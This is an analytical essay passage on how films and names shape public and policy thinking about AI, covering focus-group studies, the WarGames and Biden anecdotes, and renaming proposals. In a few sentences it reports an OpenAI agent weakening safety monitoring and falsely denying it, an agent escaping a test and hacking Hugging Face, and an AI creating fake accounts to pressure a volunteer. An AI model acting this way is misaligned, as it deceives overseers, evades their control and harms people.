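Vicsek and Pinter worry about the political effects of imagining such distant disasters. People have little reason to act now on a danger they place in the 22nd century, while nearer problems, such as biased software, are less memorable because no famous story features them. The worry is reasonable, but the interviews are weak evidence for it, because the interviewers asked people to look 50 to 100 years ahead, which encouraged distant answers. Hoes and Gilardi showed people headlines about AI catastrophes and found no consistent sign that the headlines distracted anyone from present harms.

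The students were also young, educated and from a single capital city. Vicsek and Pinter note that such people may be less afraid of AI than others. Language and country probably matter less, since the students' examples came from Hollywood and other Western film and television, and none was a specifically Hungarian story.

### Before and after ChatGPT

In the first round of interviews, several students said that their only experience was with assistants such as Siri, which they didn't regard as genuine AI. Their idea of AI probably came in part from films, and the assistants fell short of it. Bogost drew the same contrast in 2017. The opposite case would be a student who expects too much of Siri because of HAL.

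By the second round, many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Vicsek and Pinter report that the students also relied less on films, but don't give a count that would show how large the change was. The second group was also made up of different people, who had seen about three more years of news about AI. Still, the change fits the idea that real machines gradually replace fictional ones in what people understand by a word.

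An older study found something similar. Pintér reports that in 2013 Ulrike Bruckenberger and colleagues interviewed people as they met a robot built for city streets. Films had raised people's expectations of robots and given them some fears, but both became more realistic once they met the robot.

Some students thought that using ChatGPT showed how much the films exaggerated. Others reasoned that if a program could already talk this fluently, the films might not be so far off.

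The first group underestimated AI in one area, art. They often assumed that it wouldn't produce real art in the foreseeable future, if ever. The detective in *I, Robot* makes the same assumption when he asks a robot whether it can write a symphony. Three years later the assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already replacing artists.

### British groups on crops, clones and nanobots

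Long before ChatGPT, researchers in the UK heard people use fiction in this way when discussing subjects other than AI. For *Science fiction fears?*, Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) held 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales. The groups discussed genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology, which is engineering on the scale of molecules. Together, participants named more than 40 relevant books and films.

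The researchers also counted references to fiction in six months of British press coverage, which makes a comparison possible:

| Technology | Press articles that refer to fiction | Role of fiction in the groups | Concern in the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops | 9% | Small; few people could name a story | Highest |
| Stem cells and cloning (human genetics in the press count) | 13% | Frequent, but secondary to the news | In between |
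| Nanotechnology | 26% | Often the first or only thing people knew | Lowest |

If science fiction were the main source of fear, the order in the last column would be reversed. Three technologies are too few to establish a pattern, and people may have been calm about nanotechnology only because they had hardly heard of it. But the groups gave clear reasons for disliking GM crops, and none came from fiction. Participants distrusted companies such as Monsanto, remembered the BSE ("mad cow") crisis and wanted to know what they were eating. When one participant mentioned *The Day of the Triffids*, in which walking plants kill people, another replied that the scary part was a multinational's profits.

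"Frankenstein" came up in about half the groups, usually as shorthand for scientists who meddle with nature or don't know when to stop. Hardly anyone used the story as evidence that science could go wrong. People cited real events for that, including the thalidomide disaster and Nazi atrocities.

Only one discussion group, made up of Muslim women, had strong reservations about nanotechnology, and these drew on both fiction and personal experience. The women began with a fictional technology that could identify people on sight. They feared it because of the suspicion Muslims had faced since the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they then discussed at length.

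Participants were more willing to believe in fictional benefits than in fictional dangers. They pointed out that *Star Trek* had flip phones before anyone owned one, and that surgeons could now transplant faces, as in the film *Face/Off*. They also looked forward to vehicles that would end the trouble of parking. The students in Budapest similarly expected convenience and found disaster far-fetched. The focus groups in Texas had much the same attitude, and only one person in them thought a doomsday caused by AI was realistic.

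Most participants wanted to appear able to tell fact from fiction, so Hughes and Kitzinger were wary of relying too heavily on what people said about themselves. They also looked at how people used stories in argument. This is a sensible check, but it can't show what the same people would have thought if they had never seen the films.

### When a name brings the film with it

One of the 20 British groups did mix up fiction and fact, and the confusion came from the word "cloning". Its members had never heard of stem cell research and guessed that it was about plant stems. They did not know the term "therapeutic cloning" either, but they knew "cloning" from Dolly the sheep and from films, so they assumed that a human clone would be the same age as the original, think the same thoughts and even blink at the same time. After the facilitator explained stem cell research, they concluded that fiction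 had misled them.

No other interview or focus group described here matches the shared-name argument so closely. One name for this area of research led people to draw false beliefs from films, while another made them think of gardening. But this was only one group of five to eight people, who had almost no other information. The other 19 groups had seen or heard of many of the same films without becoming so confused.

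The word "nanotechnology" also reminded people of fiction. When the facilitator asked whether anyone had heard of it, one participant replied that nanobots "rebuilt Red Dwarf", the spaceship in the British television comedy of that name. Others remembered tiny robots healing an android in *Star Trek*. Because fiction and research shared a name, people carried ideas from one to the other, but in this case the ideas were mostly hopes.

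People may also confuse fiction and reality when the facts are hard to get. For their study *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence*, Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues (2024) held four online focus groups with 20 people in the UK, aged 18 to 70. One participant couldn't tell whether half of what came to mind was "actually real" or from a film or television show. Many assumed the armed forces were already using various AI technologies.

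Military secrecy probably explains part of the difference from Budapest. The participants in the defence study distrusted the news media and believed the public heard about new weapons years late, so they had little to check a film against. They were also talking about the present. It was easier for the students to keep fiction and fact apart, because nobody can mistake a robot war in 2120 for something the army has already done.

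### Worries that sound like a plot

A few of the students in Budapest found the films' portrayals of AI so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about it, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. They don't say exactly how many students reacted this way, but even a small number matters for surveys. If a film makes one viewer more afraid and another less, the average doesn't change, and a researcher who looks only at averages will conclude that the film had no effect.

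Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern about AI because it sounds like science fiction. They didn't measure this, but some people in the British groups reacted in a similar way. One woman laughed at the term "Franken foods" because it made her think of monster carrots chasing people down the street, and she dismissed the campaign against GM crops as scaremongering. Another giggled at a novel in which murderous nanobots couldn't work out how to get into a car.

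The same could happen with AI. Someone who hears that an OpenAI agent weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so may think of Skynet, smile and stop listening, even though it really happened.

Experts can also use fiction to avoid an argument. Kitzinger interviewed scientists and policymakers and studied documents and media coverage for a 2010 article on what she called the "sci-fi alibi". As Pintér summarises it, scientists attributed public fears about a technology to science fiction, which let them dismiss the fears without discussing them. Kitzinger also found a double standard in which frightening stories were seen as a harmful influence on the public, but hopeful ones as an acceptable inspiration for scientists.

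The shared-name argument can provide the same excuse. A company can avoid answering people who distrust its software by saying they do so only because they have seen *The Terminator*. The British groups would have objected to GM crops even if there had been no films about killer plants, and a worker doesn't need to have seen a film to fear that an AI system will take her job.

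## Cases from government, companies and the news

A story can also affect policy or products by reaching one powerful person, whatever the public thinks of it. The two best-documented cases in government involve American presidents who watched a film at Camp David, their country retreat. Neither case proves much unless we consider what would probably have happened if the president had watched something else.

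### Reagan's question about *WarGames*

In *WarGames*, a teenager dials into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, worried that the break-in was implausible because they assumed the military kept such a computer off the public telephone lines. They asked Willis Ware, the head of computer science at the RAND Corporation think tank. Ware, who had helped design software for the real NORAD computer, told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends, and that anyone who dialled the right number could get in. Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, bases this history on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library.

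Lasker had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, he recalls seeing Nancy Reagan in a motorcade shortly before the film opened and phoning her office the next day to arrange a screening. President Reagan saw the film on 4 June 1983, the day after its release.

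The following Wednesday, Reagan met his advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear weapons. He put down his index cards, told them the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether something like it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him, "the problem is much worse than you think." In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of telecommunications and computers.

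A CIA officer's cover note to an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), describes some of the steps in between. A member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August 1983, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The note doesn't mention the film or the question.

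The government already had a policy on protecting its communications, and the new directive partly revised it. But the CIA officer also wrote that the inclusion of computers significantly changed the draft's scope, and Reagan had asked about computers. If the film influenced the directive, it was most likely by prompting this addition. The NSA also had its own reasons for the change. According to Kaplan, the agency had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications and knew that others could do the same to American ones.

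The question was also much older than the film. In *Dark Territory*, Kaplan traces it to a paper Ware wrote in 1967, just before the Defense Department launched the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Ware warned that once many people could reach a computer through a network, a skilled intruder could browse its files. The project's chief scientist asked his superior not to burden the team with a security requirement. Sixteen years later, Vessey's staff took Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had learned of the problem early from Ware, an old friend. Ware had also informed the film that prompted Reagan's question.

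Without *WarGames*, the government would probably still have adopted a policy on computer security within a few years. In 1983 a group of young hackers called the 414s broke into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and a New York cancer hospital, which would have raised the same question. In 1985 Congress's auditors, the GAO, testified that the directive was in line with the main recommendations of a House subcommittee (*The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies*). The film probably made the policy come somewhat sooner by getting the president personally interested.

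Lawmakers also watched clips from the film at hearings on whether to pass a law against hacking, the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston writes in New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018). In 1984 they passed the first federal provisions against hacking, which led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, still in force today. Bankston adds in the oral history that the film was treated at the hearings as a realistic picture of the threat. This use of the film as evidence was more direct than Reagan's.

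The directive put the NSA in charge of securing government computers, and many in Congress objected to a spy agency having that power at home. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* explains that Congress later limited the agency to technical assistance on civilian systems. Kaplan writes that the issue then disappeared from high-level politics until the mid-1990s.

Kaplan's account of Reagan's question is good evidence that a film can put a question in a president's mind, but it gives little support to the shared-name argument. In that account, Reagan asked about the hacker, not the thinking machine. Although the film's computer nearly starts a war by itself, the published text of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) deals with spies, terrorists and criminals who break into systems. Reagan also came away believing, correctly,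 that people could break into military computers.

Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with the Reagans, recalls that Nancy Reagan was the first to ask whether it could really happen, and he understood her to mean an accidental nuclear war. He thinks the film reinforced her husband's wish to get rid of nuclear weapons. But he says Reagan had formed his opinions on those weapons and on the Soviet Union long before, and he flatly denies that films shaped policy on either, though he doesn't extend that denial to computer security.

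### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), the villain is the Entity, a sentient AI that sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in the Associated Press article *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* that President Joe Biden had watched the film at Camp David one weekend before he signed the executive order on AI. Their source, Biden's deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, had watched it with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

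Nobody has published the date of the screening. The rest of the sequence can be pieced together from the AP report, a government fact sheet called the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and a profile of Reed, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The White House publishes its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
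| Spring 2023 | Three critics of the technology industry warn Reed about voice cloning and automated hacking |
| May 2023 | Biden meets the heads of four AI companies |
| June 2023 | Biden meets AI researchers in San Francisco |
| July 2023 | The film opens in cinemas |
| 21 July 2023 | The White House announces that it is developing an executive order |
| 26 October 2023 | Biden and his aides spend 70 minutes on a final review of the order |
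| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order |

The film came out on 11 July, according to the local radio station WFMK, only ten days before the announcement. Even if Biden saw it that day, his staff had already been working on AI policy for months.

The Entity had little influence on the order's contents either. The order dealt with privacy, civil rights, workers and labels for AI-generated content, none of which would have prevented the sinking of the submarine in the film. Labels are a response to fakes, and Reed told the AP that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog and had heard a voice cloned from three seconds of speech. The requirement that developers share the results of safety tests is closer to the danger in the film, but seven companies had already promised the White House on 21 July that they would test their systems before release. Without the film, Biden would almost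 certainly have signed much the same order at about the same time.

The anecdote nevertheless grew within days. On 30 October Fortune (2023) published a version of the AP's report, which also described how a Nobel Prize-winning physicist and another scientist had briefed Biden on AI. Two days later, Fortune stated that the film had "helped inspire" him to sign the order, and quoted the same remark by Reed. The political scientist Drezner, in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, collected six more similar headlines, including one in which the AV Club said that Biden had apparently started to take AI seriously after the film. He found that none of the articles had any information about the order that wasn't in the AP's report. Drezner teaches and writes about popular culture and policy, so he isn't hostile to the idea that one can influence the other. He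 suspects that the fakes made more of an impression on Biden, and the film on Reed.

The machine in *WarGames* is called a computer, while the Entity in *Mission: Impossible* is called an AI, like the products that Biden's order regulated. If the name were important, *Mission: Impossible* should be the stronger example of influence, but it is much weaker. Two cases can't show whether the name matters, and Biden heard about AI from so many people in 2023 that any effect of the film would be hard to detect.

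### Films as demonstrations

David Kirby, who studies the scientists who advise film-makers, calls the route from Ware to Reagan "The WarGames Effect". He told MEL Magazine that many advisers work on films because they want to scare the public into supporting a cause. Advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, for instance, hoped to reduce the "giggle factor" in discussions of asteroid impacts. Kirby says that people took the danger more seriously after both films came out in 1998, and that public hearings followed.

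Films can also advertise an invention. Kirby argues that a device that works on screen can persuade a large audience that the real thing is possible, useful and safe, even if nobody has built it yet. One of his examples is *Minority Report* (2002), in which a detective sorts through images by waving his gloved hands in front of a screen. John Underkoffler, a researcher from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed the gestures for the film and later founded a company to sell such interfaces. The film brought him publicity, but he had already worked on related ideas before it. Another of Kirby's examples, *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), generated enthusiasm for virtual reality even though it is a horror film.

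The best-known case at an AI company concerns *Her*, in which Scarlett Johansson voices Samantha. According to a statement by Johansson, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked her in September 2023 to become a voice of ChatGPT and told her that people would find her voice comforting. She declined. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, using a voice called Sky, and Altman posted "her" on X. Johansson complained that Sky sounded so much like her that her closest friends couldn't tell the difference. Her lawyers asked how the company had made the voice, and OpenAI withdrew it.

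OpenAI replied that Sky was the natural voice of another actress, whom it had cast before Altman approached Johansson. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show* (2024) supported this account. The public evidence shows that Altman wanted the actress who had played Samantha and that he invited people to compare his product with the film, but it doesn't show that the company set out to copy the character.

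*Her* affected the casting and publicity for ChatGPT's voice much more than the technology. Siri and Alexa had been talking for years, so ChatGPT would have been given a voice even if the film had never been made. But Altman would hardly have posted the word "her", and he would have had less reason to ask Scarlett Johansson to voice ChatGPT. Samantha and ChatGPT would have seemed alike whatever they were called, because both speak. The comparison could still mislead customers into thinking that ChatGPT has real feelings, as Samantha does in the film.

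Fiction also gets into AI systems themselves, because large language models learn from text that includes many stories about how an AI might behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports that older Claude models behaved better after training on stories of AIs behaving well. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on practice in advising people on ethical dilemmas, also helped. The result makes it plausible that stories about murderous computers make models behave somewhat worse, but the study didn't measure the effect of fiction already in the training text. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, says in TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us "good" AI* that companies have designed chatbot personas with stories about AI in mind and even trained them on those stories, so it isn't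 surprising that chatbots seem to fulfil people's expectations. She doesn't blame science fiction for this. If she is right, a user who thinks a chatbot sounds like a film character may have noticed a real resemblance.

### Terminators in the news

People also come across the Terminator in news reports about AI. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is the longest record of how a newspaper has covered AI. In it, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed New York Times coverage from 1986 to 2016. They paid people online to read paragraphs that mentioned AI and judge how optimistic each one was and which hopes or fears it contained.

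Coverage increased sharply after 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout the 30 years. Fears of losing control of AI and worries about ethics and jobs became more common towards the end of the period, while hopes for healthcare and education also grew. The mostly hopeful coverage suggests that *The Terminator*, which came out in 1984, before any of these articles, did not set the tone for journalists. Despite its title, the study measured what the newspaper printed, not what the public perceived, and its data end six years before ChatGPT. But Brewer and colleagues also found more stories about progress than about loss of control in their sample from 2020.

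Even a hopeful article about AI can appear under a frightening picture, and people with opposing aims have complained that editors choose the Terminator. Hermann objects because the picture makes ordinary software look dangerous. Emilia Javorsky, who has made the same complaint, works for an institute that campaigns about the dangers of AI. She told Scientific American that people who try to imagine a powerful AI tend to think of a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems have no malevolence. A reader who thinks only a malicious machine can be dangerous may dismiss a warning about one that does harm while carrying out its task.

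Film references were easy to find in the news of 2026:

- In June, an Indian news agency published a piece by Bhattacharya (2026), in *AI poised at threshold of 'Terminator' moment*, which opened with a viral video of a dancing robot that hit a boy in the face.
- In July, after an OpenAI agent had broken out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face, a Malaysian newspaper ran The Star's *'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026) and reminded readers of James Cameron's screenplay for *The Terminator*.
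- In September, a dispute between President Trump and other leaders over AI became Euronews' *Killer robots or super intelligence?* (2026).

The June article used a clumsy dancing robot to introduce a claim about AI in general, and critics complain about this kind of mixing. The July comparison has a stronger basis because a program really had escaped from its test, although it did not cause a nuclear war.

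These examples came from a search for film references, so they can't show how common such references are. Measuring that requires counting them across all the articles on a subject, as Hughes and Kitzinger did for the British press. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for coverage of AI in 2025 and 2026, or counted how many reports about chatbots carry a picture of a robot.

It is also unclear how the references affect readers. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments didn't test whether mentioning Skynet makes a headline more alarming or easier to laugh off. A picture of a robot could matter more than the mention, because people who scroll past the article still see the picture.

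### Why famous cases mislead

The Reagans invited staff to watch films with them at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights, starting on their first weekend there. They probably watched hundreds over eight years. One, *WarGames*, led Reagan to ask a question about computers that people still write about. Films that had no such effect get little attention, but any estimate of how often films influence policy has to count them too. Kaplan, who did most to make the *WarGames* story known, opens his article by saying that films rarely influence policy.

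A film and a policy can also have a common cause. Ware's warnings helped to shape *WarGames*, and they had also been circulating among the officials who wrote the directive, so the film and the directive would have resembled each other even if Reagan had never seen *WarGames*.

The people who tell these stories usually have some reason to like them. Lasker co-wrote *WarGames*, and Bankston chose to write about it when an editor asked him for a piece on his favourite film. Researchers have an interest too. The University of Cambridge's *AI narratives*, a page about the impact of a research project on stories about AI, credits the project with alerting policymakers to the influence of narratives, but names no policy that changed as a result. These interests don't make the stories untrue, but they do mean that nobody promotes the cases in which a film made no difference.

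A remark by Trump shows how little it would take to create another case. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he responded to warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence by saying that "robots" would not be attacking humans any time soon. No report connects the remark with a film. It sounds like a reply to *The Terminator*, but survey respondents often say "robot" when they mean AI. If an aide had mentioned that Trump watched *The Terminator* the previous weekend, the remark would now be a third presidential anecdote, with no better evidence of what caused it.

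Some people trace Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which critics called "Star Wars", to a death ray in *Murder in the Air*, a 1940 film he starred in. Others trace it to the glass domes that protect Martian cities in the Edgar Rice Burroughs novels he read as a boy. Bankston leaves both theories open but has better evidence for a different influence. The science fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle led a council that sent Reagan reports on space policy, and Reagan used some of their language in the speech that announced the plan. In that case the writers influenced him by lobbying, as any other advisers might.

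Burroughs may still have influenced Reagan. When someone picks up an idea at twelve and acts on it at seventy, reporters have no screening date to link to the decision. Famous cases therefore exaggerate the effect of a single film on a single decision, but we can't use them to measure the slower influence of stories that a president, an engineer or an editor grew up with.

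## Proposals to change the name, the explanation or the stories

Writers who think films mislead people about software have proposed three kinds of remedy. A new name might stop people from treating HAL and ChatGPT as the same kind of thing. Keeping the name but explaining it better would discourage people from applying what they know about HAL to ChatGPT. New stories would change what people learn about thinking machines.

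### A research centre gives up "AI"

In *Artifice and Intelligence*, Tucker (2022) announced that the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school, which she directs, would immediately stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". She argued that these terms replace descriptions that would let ordinary people understand what companies and governments are doing. In her view, companies spread the terms through marketing, and governments that want to watch people have little reason to object.

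Tucker started from the mathematician Alan Turing's prediction that by the end of the 20th century people would speak of thinking machines without being contradicted. She thought this had come true without the progress in computing that Turing had also expected. She was writing eight months before ChatGPT's release, and her claim about progress is much harder to defend now.

Her evidence about the public came from a 2021 research brief by the FrameWorks Institute, based on conversations with people about predictive algorithms. People wanted the algorithm to have "good data" but didn't seem to notice that somebody had built it, and they thought of its predictions as a kind of divination. Tucker concluded that people don't know what AI is and assume it is smarter than they are. But they thought of divination even though the conversations were about "predictive algorithms", the sort of duller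 term that critics of "AI" recommend.

She mentions fiction only briefly in her essay, and her case against the name depends little on it. She writes that the AI demon of the stories threatens to rob people of their agency, but that the real threat to agency comes from corporate greed and political control.

Tucker called the decision a creative practice rather than a new taboo, and wrote that part of the point was to find out what would happen. The Center doesn't seem to have published any findings, and it is unclear whether it still follows the rule.

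### "Applied statistics" and SALAMI

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested "applied statistics" as a replacement. In a Financial Times interview that Gruber (2023) quotes, Chiang repeated a joke that "artificial intelligence" was "a poor choice of words in 1954", though the term dates from 1955. He thought a different phrase might have prevented much of today's confusion, and he immediately offered this one when the interviewer asked. In a longer extract on Grimmett's website, he says nobody uses it because it's "not as sexy".

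"Applied statistics" is a fair description of how developers train a language model, but it gives a poor idea of what the model can do. Someone told that applied statistics will handle her email may picture averages and bar charts, and not think to check what the program has sent in her name. Gruber agreed with Chiang in 2023 that chatbots produce only a powerful illusion of low-level intelligence. Since then, models produced by the same kind of training have proved the local smoothing conjecture, which most people would not expect of applied statistics.

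In 2019 the Italian technologist Stefano Quintarelli made a less serious proposal to call these programs Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences, or SALAMI. The newsletter Creative Good repeats the questions he used to advertise the name, such as whether SALAMI will have emotions and whether you could fall in love with a SALAMI.

Quintarelli's acronym, SALAMI, makes questions about a program's mind sound ridiculous because salami is a sausage, but it doesn't answer them. If "salami" were our word for dogs, "Does a salami have emotions?" would sound just as silly, and the answer would still be yes. Dropping the word "intelligence" may remove an unfair suggestion that programs have minds, but "SALAMI" introduces an unfair suggestion that nobody needs to ask whether they do.

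Even people who liked the SALAMI joke disagreed about which words to use. On an Italian mailing list, Giacomo (2019) replied within days that "learning" was still too human and that the programs were ordinary software, with bugs, rather than algorithms. He kept the acronym but proposed that it stand for "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences". According to Creative Good, Bender and her co-author Hanna like "SALAMI" and "mathy maths", but they also argue that much of what people understand as AI is automation. "Automation" is a familiar word that describes the X-ray sorter well but is a poor fit for a chatbot with which someone discusses her divorce.

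The philosopher David Gunkel points out that "applied statistics" and "SALAMI" describe only recent methods, not older AI programs that followed hand-written rules. He would go back to "cybernetics", the name McCarthy wanted to avoid. Its standard example is a thermostat, which controls the temperature of a room without anyone wondering whether it understands heat. Gunkel likes the word because it directs attention to what a machine decides and does, and leaves open whether the machine has a mind. But it is an odd choice for anyone worried about the influence of films, because in the *Terminator* series a company called Cyberdyne Systems develops Skynet and the killer robot is a "cybernetic organism".

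Most substitutes are also unfamiliar, as "machine learning" was to the British public and "large language model" was to Willison's readers. In early 2024 Willison noticed that some people had begun to write "large multimodal model" for programs that also handle images, another term for readers to learn. A writer who uses an unfamiliar term has to explain it, usually by mentioning ChatGPT or AI. Readers then learn that the new term means AI and can apply their old ideas about AI to it.

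### "Super intelligence" by presidential order

The largest attempt to rename AI has gone in the opposite direction. In September 2026, President Trump ordered all federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, as Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). "It's not artificial, it's super," he said on 4 December, and called the new term much more accurate. Herbert Simon also disliked the word "artificial", but his objection was that it suggested a sham.

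If the aim is to separate software from fiction, "super intelligence" is a worse name than "artificial intelligence". Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) objects that the term already describes hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Tucker had also called the demon in the stories "a super intelligence". The new name is unlikely to reassure a patient who worries about an AI that sorts X-rays.

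The order has had mixed results. On 13 November, after a reported telecommunications failure stopped all flights in the United States, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be to blame. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied. In *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking. Three weeks later, Giella found that some federal agencies still used "AI".

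Unlike Chiang and Quintarelli, the president can give these agencies orders, yet after more than two months some of them still hadn't changed the word. Mullin's reply also shows why a new name may not achieve much at first. Mullin and the reporter both knew that SI meant AI, so whatever the reporter believed about AI also applied to SI.

Pollsters could take advantage of the order by asking half their respondents about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "super intelligence". But Trump has said that anyone who doesn't use his term is "the enemy", so the answers would partly reflect what people think of him.

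### Telling people that it's "not AGI"

Willison wanted to keep the name "artificial intelligence" and add a correction. In January 2024 he suggested telling people that they were thinking of science fiction, and that ChatGPT "isn't AGI, like in the movies" but just a language model that predicts the next token. He thought the vagueness of "AGI" helped here, and he didn't think the accuracy of the statement was "even up for debate".

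The vagueness of the term "AGI" did little harm in early 2024, because ChatGPT fell short of almost any definition. In late 2026, whether current models count as AGI depends on the definition. Models that do research in mathematics, design proteins and write software for a day at a time come close enough to the usual definition that people disagree about whether they meet it. Someone who also expects an AGI to be reliable, or to learn a job over several months as a new employee does, can still say that these models aren't AGI.

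People who follow the field closely disagree as well. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, a January post for the privacy group EPIC, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) called AGI "far from reality". By December, Giella had quoted a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that superintelligence was coming soon. Anyone who now says a chatbot is "not AGI" may have to defend the claim, and a listener can point out that the government calls the same chatbot super intelligence.

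The line was never very informative, because the neighbour can't learn from it whether the chatbot makes up court cases, remembers what she told it last week or could act against her instructions.

Willison had a more practical worry, that people would let these programs make decisions about others because they mistook them for the trustworthy machines of science fiction. Warning users to check a chatbot's sources because it may invent them addresses that worry directly and doesn't depend on what counts as AGI. He seemed to favor this approach in a follow-up post two days later, where he described his aim as helping people understand what AI can do and how it works, and didn't repeat the advice about AGI.

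### Describing what the software does

Tucker offered four rules in place of a new name. Her staff would describe the particular technology and how it works, admit what secrecy prevents them from knowing, name the company responsible, and write about people, never the technology, as the ones who act. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji similarly want people to stop describing chatbots with words that imply understanding, feeling or moral responsibility. The table paraphrases some of the suggested changes.

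| Instead of | Write | Suggested by |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition uses AI | Companies use huge sets of data to train algorithms that match pictures of faces | Tucker |
| Employers use AI to analyse workers' emotions | Employers use software that its makers advertise as able to label emotions, and the makers keep its workings secret | Tucker |
| States use AI to check the identity of people who claim unemployment benefits | States pay the company ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching program | Tucker |
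| The chatbot changed its mind | The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs | Williams and Tobin-Miyaji |

The first three changes are clear improvements. The new wording is longer, but it tells readers whom to complain to and is unlikely to make them think of HAL. Lawmakers have a similar reason to be specific. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that a chatbot for children and an algorithm that sets grocery prices need different rules, just as bicycles and airliners do, although both are vehicles.

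A program that does many things is harder to describe specifically. "Software that matches faces" is nearly all a reader needs to know about a face matcher, but no phrase that short covers a model that translates, writes code and books flights. When something goes wrong, a journalist can still name the model, the company and the task.

One expert whom Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested a quick check for stories about AI, which is to replace "AI" with "software" and see whether the story still makes sense. The check works well on a headline about AI that longs to be human, but it also makes nonsense of "software created fake accounts to put pressure on a volunteer", and something very like that happened in the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026.

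Williams and Tobin-Miyaji give a good example of the harm that human language can do. After X briefly suspended the chatbot Grok, people asked Grok why, and it gave different users different explanations. Elon Musk then wrote that the suspension had been "just a dumb error" and that Grok didn't know the reason. People had treated the chatbot as a witness, but it had no access to the facts and could only produce a plausible account. Similarly, a mother asked ChatGPT what had gone wrong in its conversations with her son, who had become delusional, and received long, apologetic answers that read like self-examination.

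Their other main reason is legal. If people talk about a chatbot as though it were responsible for what it does, its developer looks less responsible. EPIC has written a model law that treats chatbots as products and makes developers liable for the harm their chatbots cause. This argument would apply even if films had no influence and the public weren't confused, since a judge who knows exactly how a chatbot works still has to decide who is liable.

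The advice has less support as a way of correcting the public's beliefs. Experiments by Inie and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording made little difference to trust or opinions. The advice is also hard to follow. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji themselves write about "hallucinations" and call chatbots' answers "sycophantic", meaning flattering. They use the word because it is short and readers know at once what kind of answer to expect. Mechanical wording can also hide something important. It would have been correct to say that OpenAI's agent "produced an inaccurate output" when it falsely denied weakening the company's monitoring, but that would have made the incident sound no different from a wrong date in an essay.

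The Royal Society's *Communicating AI*, notes from a 2019 workshop, also advises researchers to avoid jargon and overloaded terms, explain the basic ideas first, and offer journalists pictures from their own laboratories. The last suggestion may be the most useful, because an editor who has a photograph of the real machine has less reason to use a picture of the Terminator.

### Wanted: boring stories

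The Royal Society's 2018 report on portrayals of AI recommends a wider range of stories, authors and main characters. It suggests that writers could compare AI with an ant colony or a business instead of a person, or draw on AI's everyday uses. One of its examples is *Conceiving Ada* (1997), in which the researcher is a woman and her AI takes the form of a dog and a bird.

The report also explains why such stories are rare. Studios approve films that resemble earlier successes, as the director Lana Wachowski has complained, and newspapers short of time and money use pictures that readers already know. Perfect worlds also make dull plots, as one of the students in Budapest noticed. But the studios' habit could also help, because they will imitate an unusual film if it makes money.

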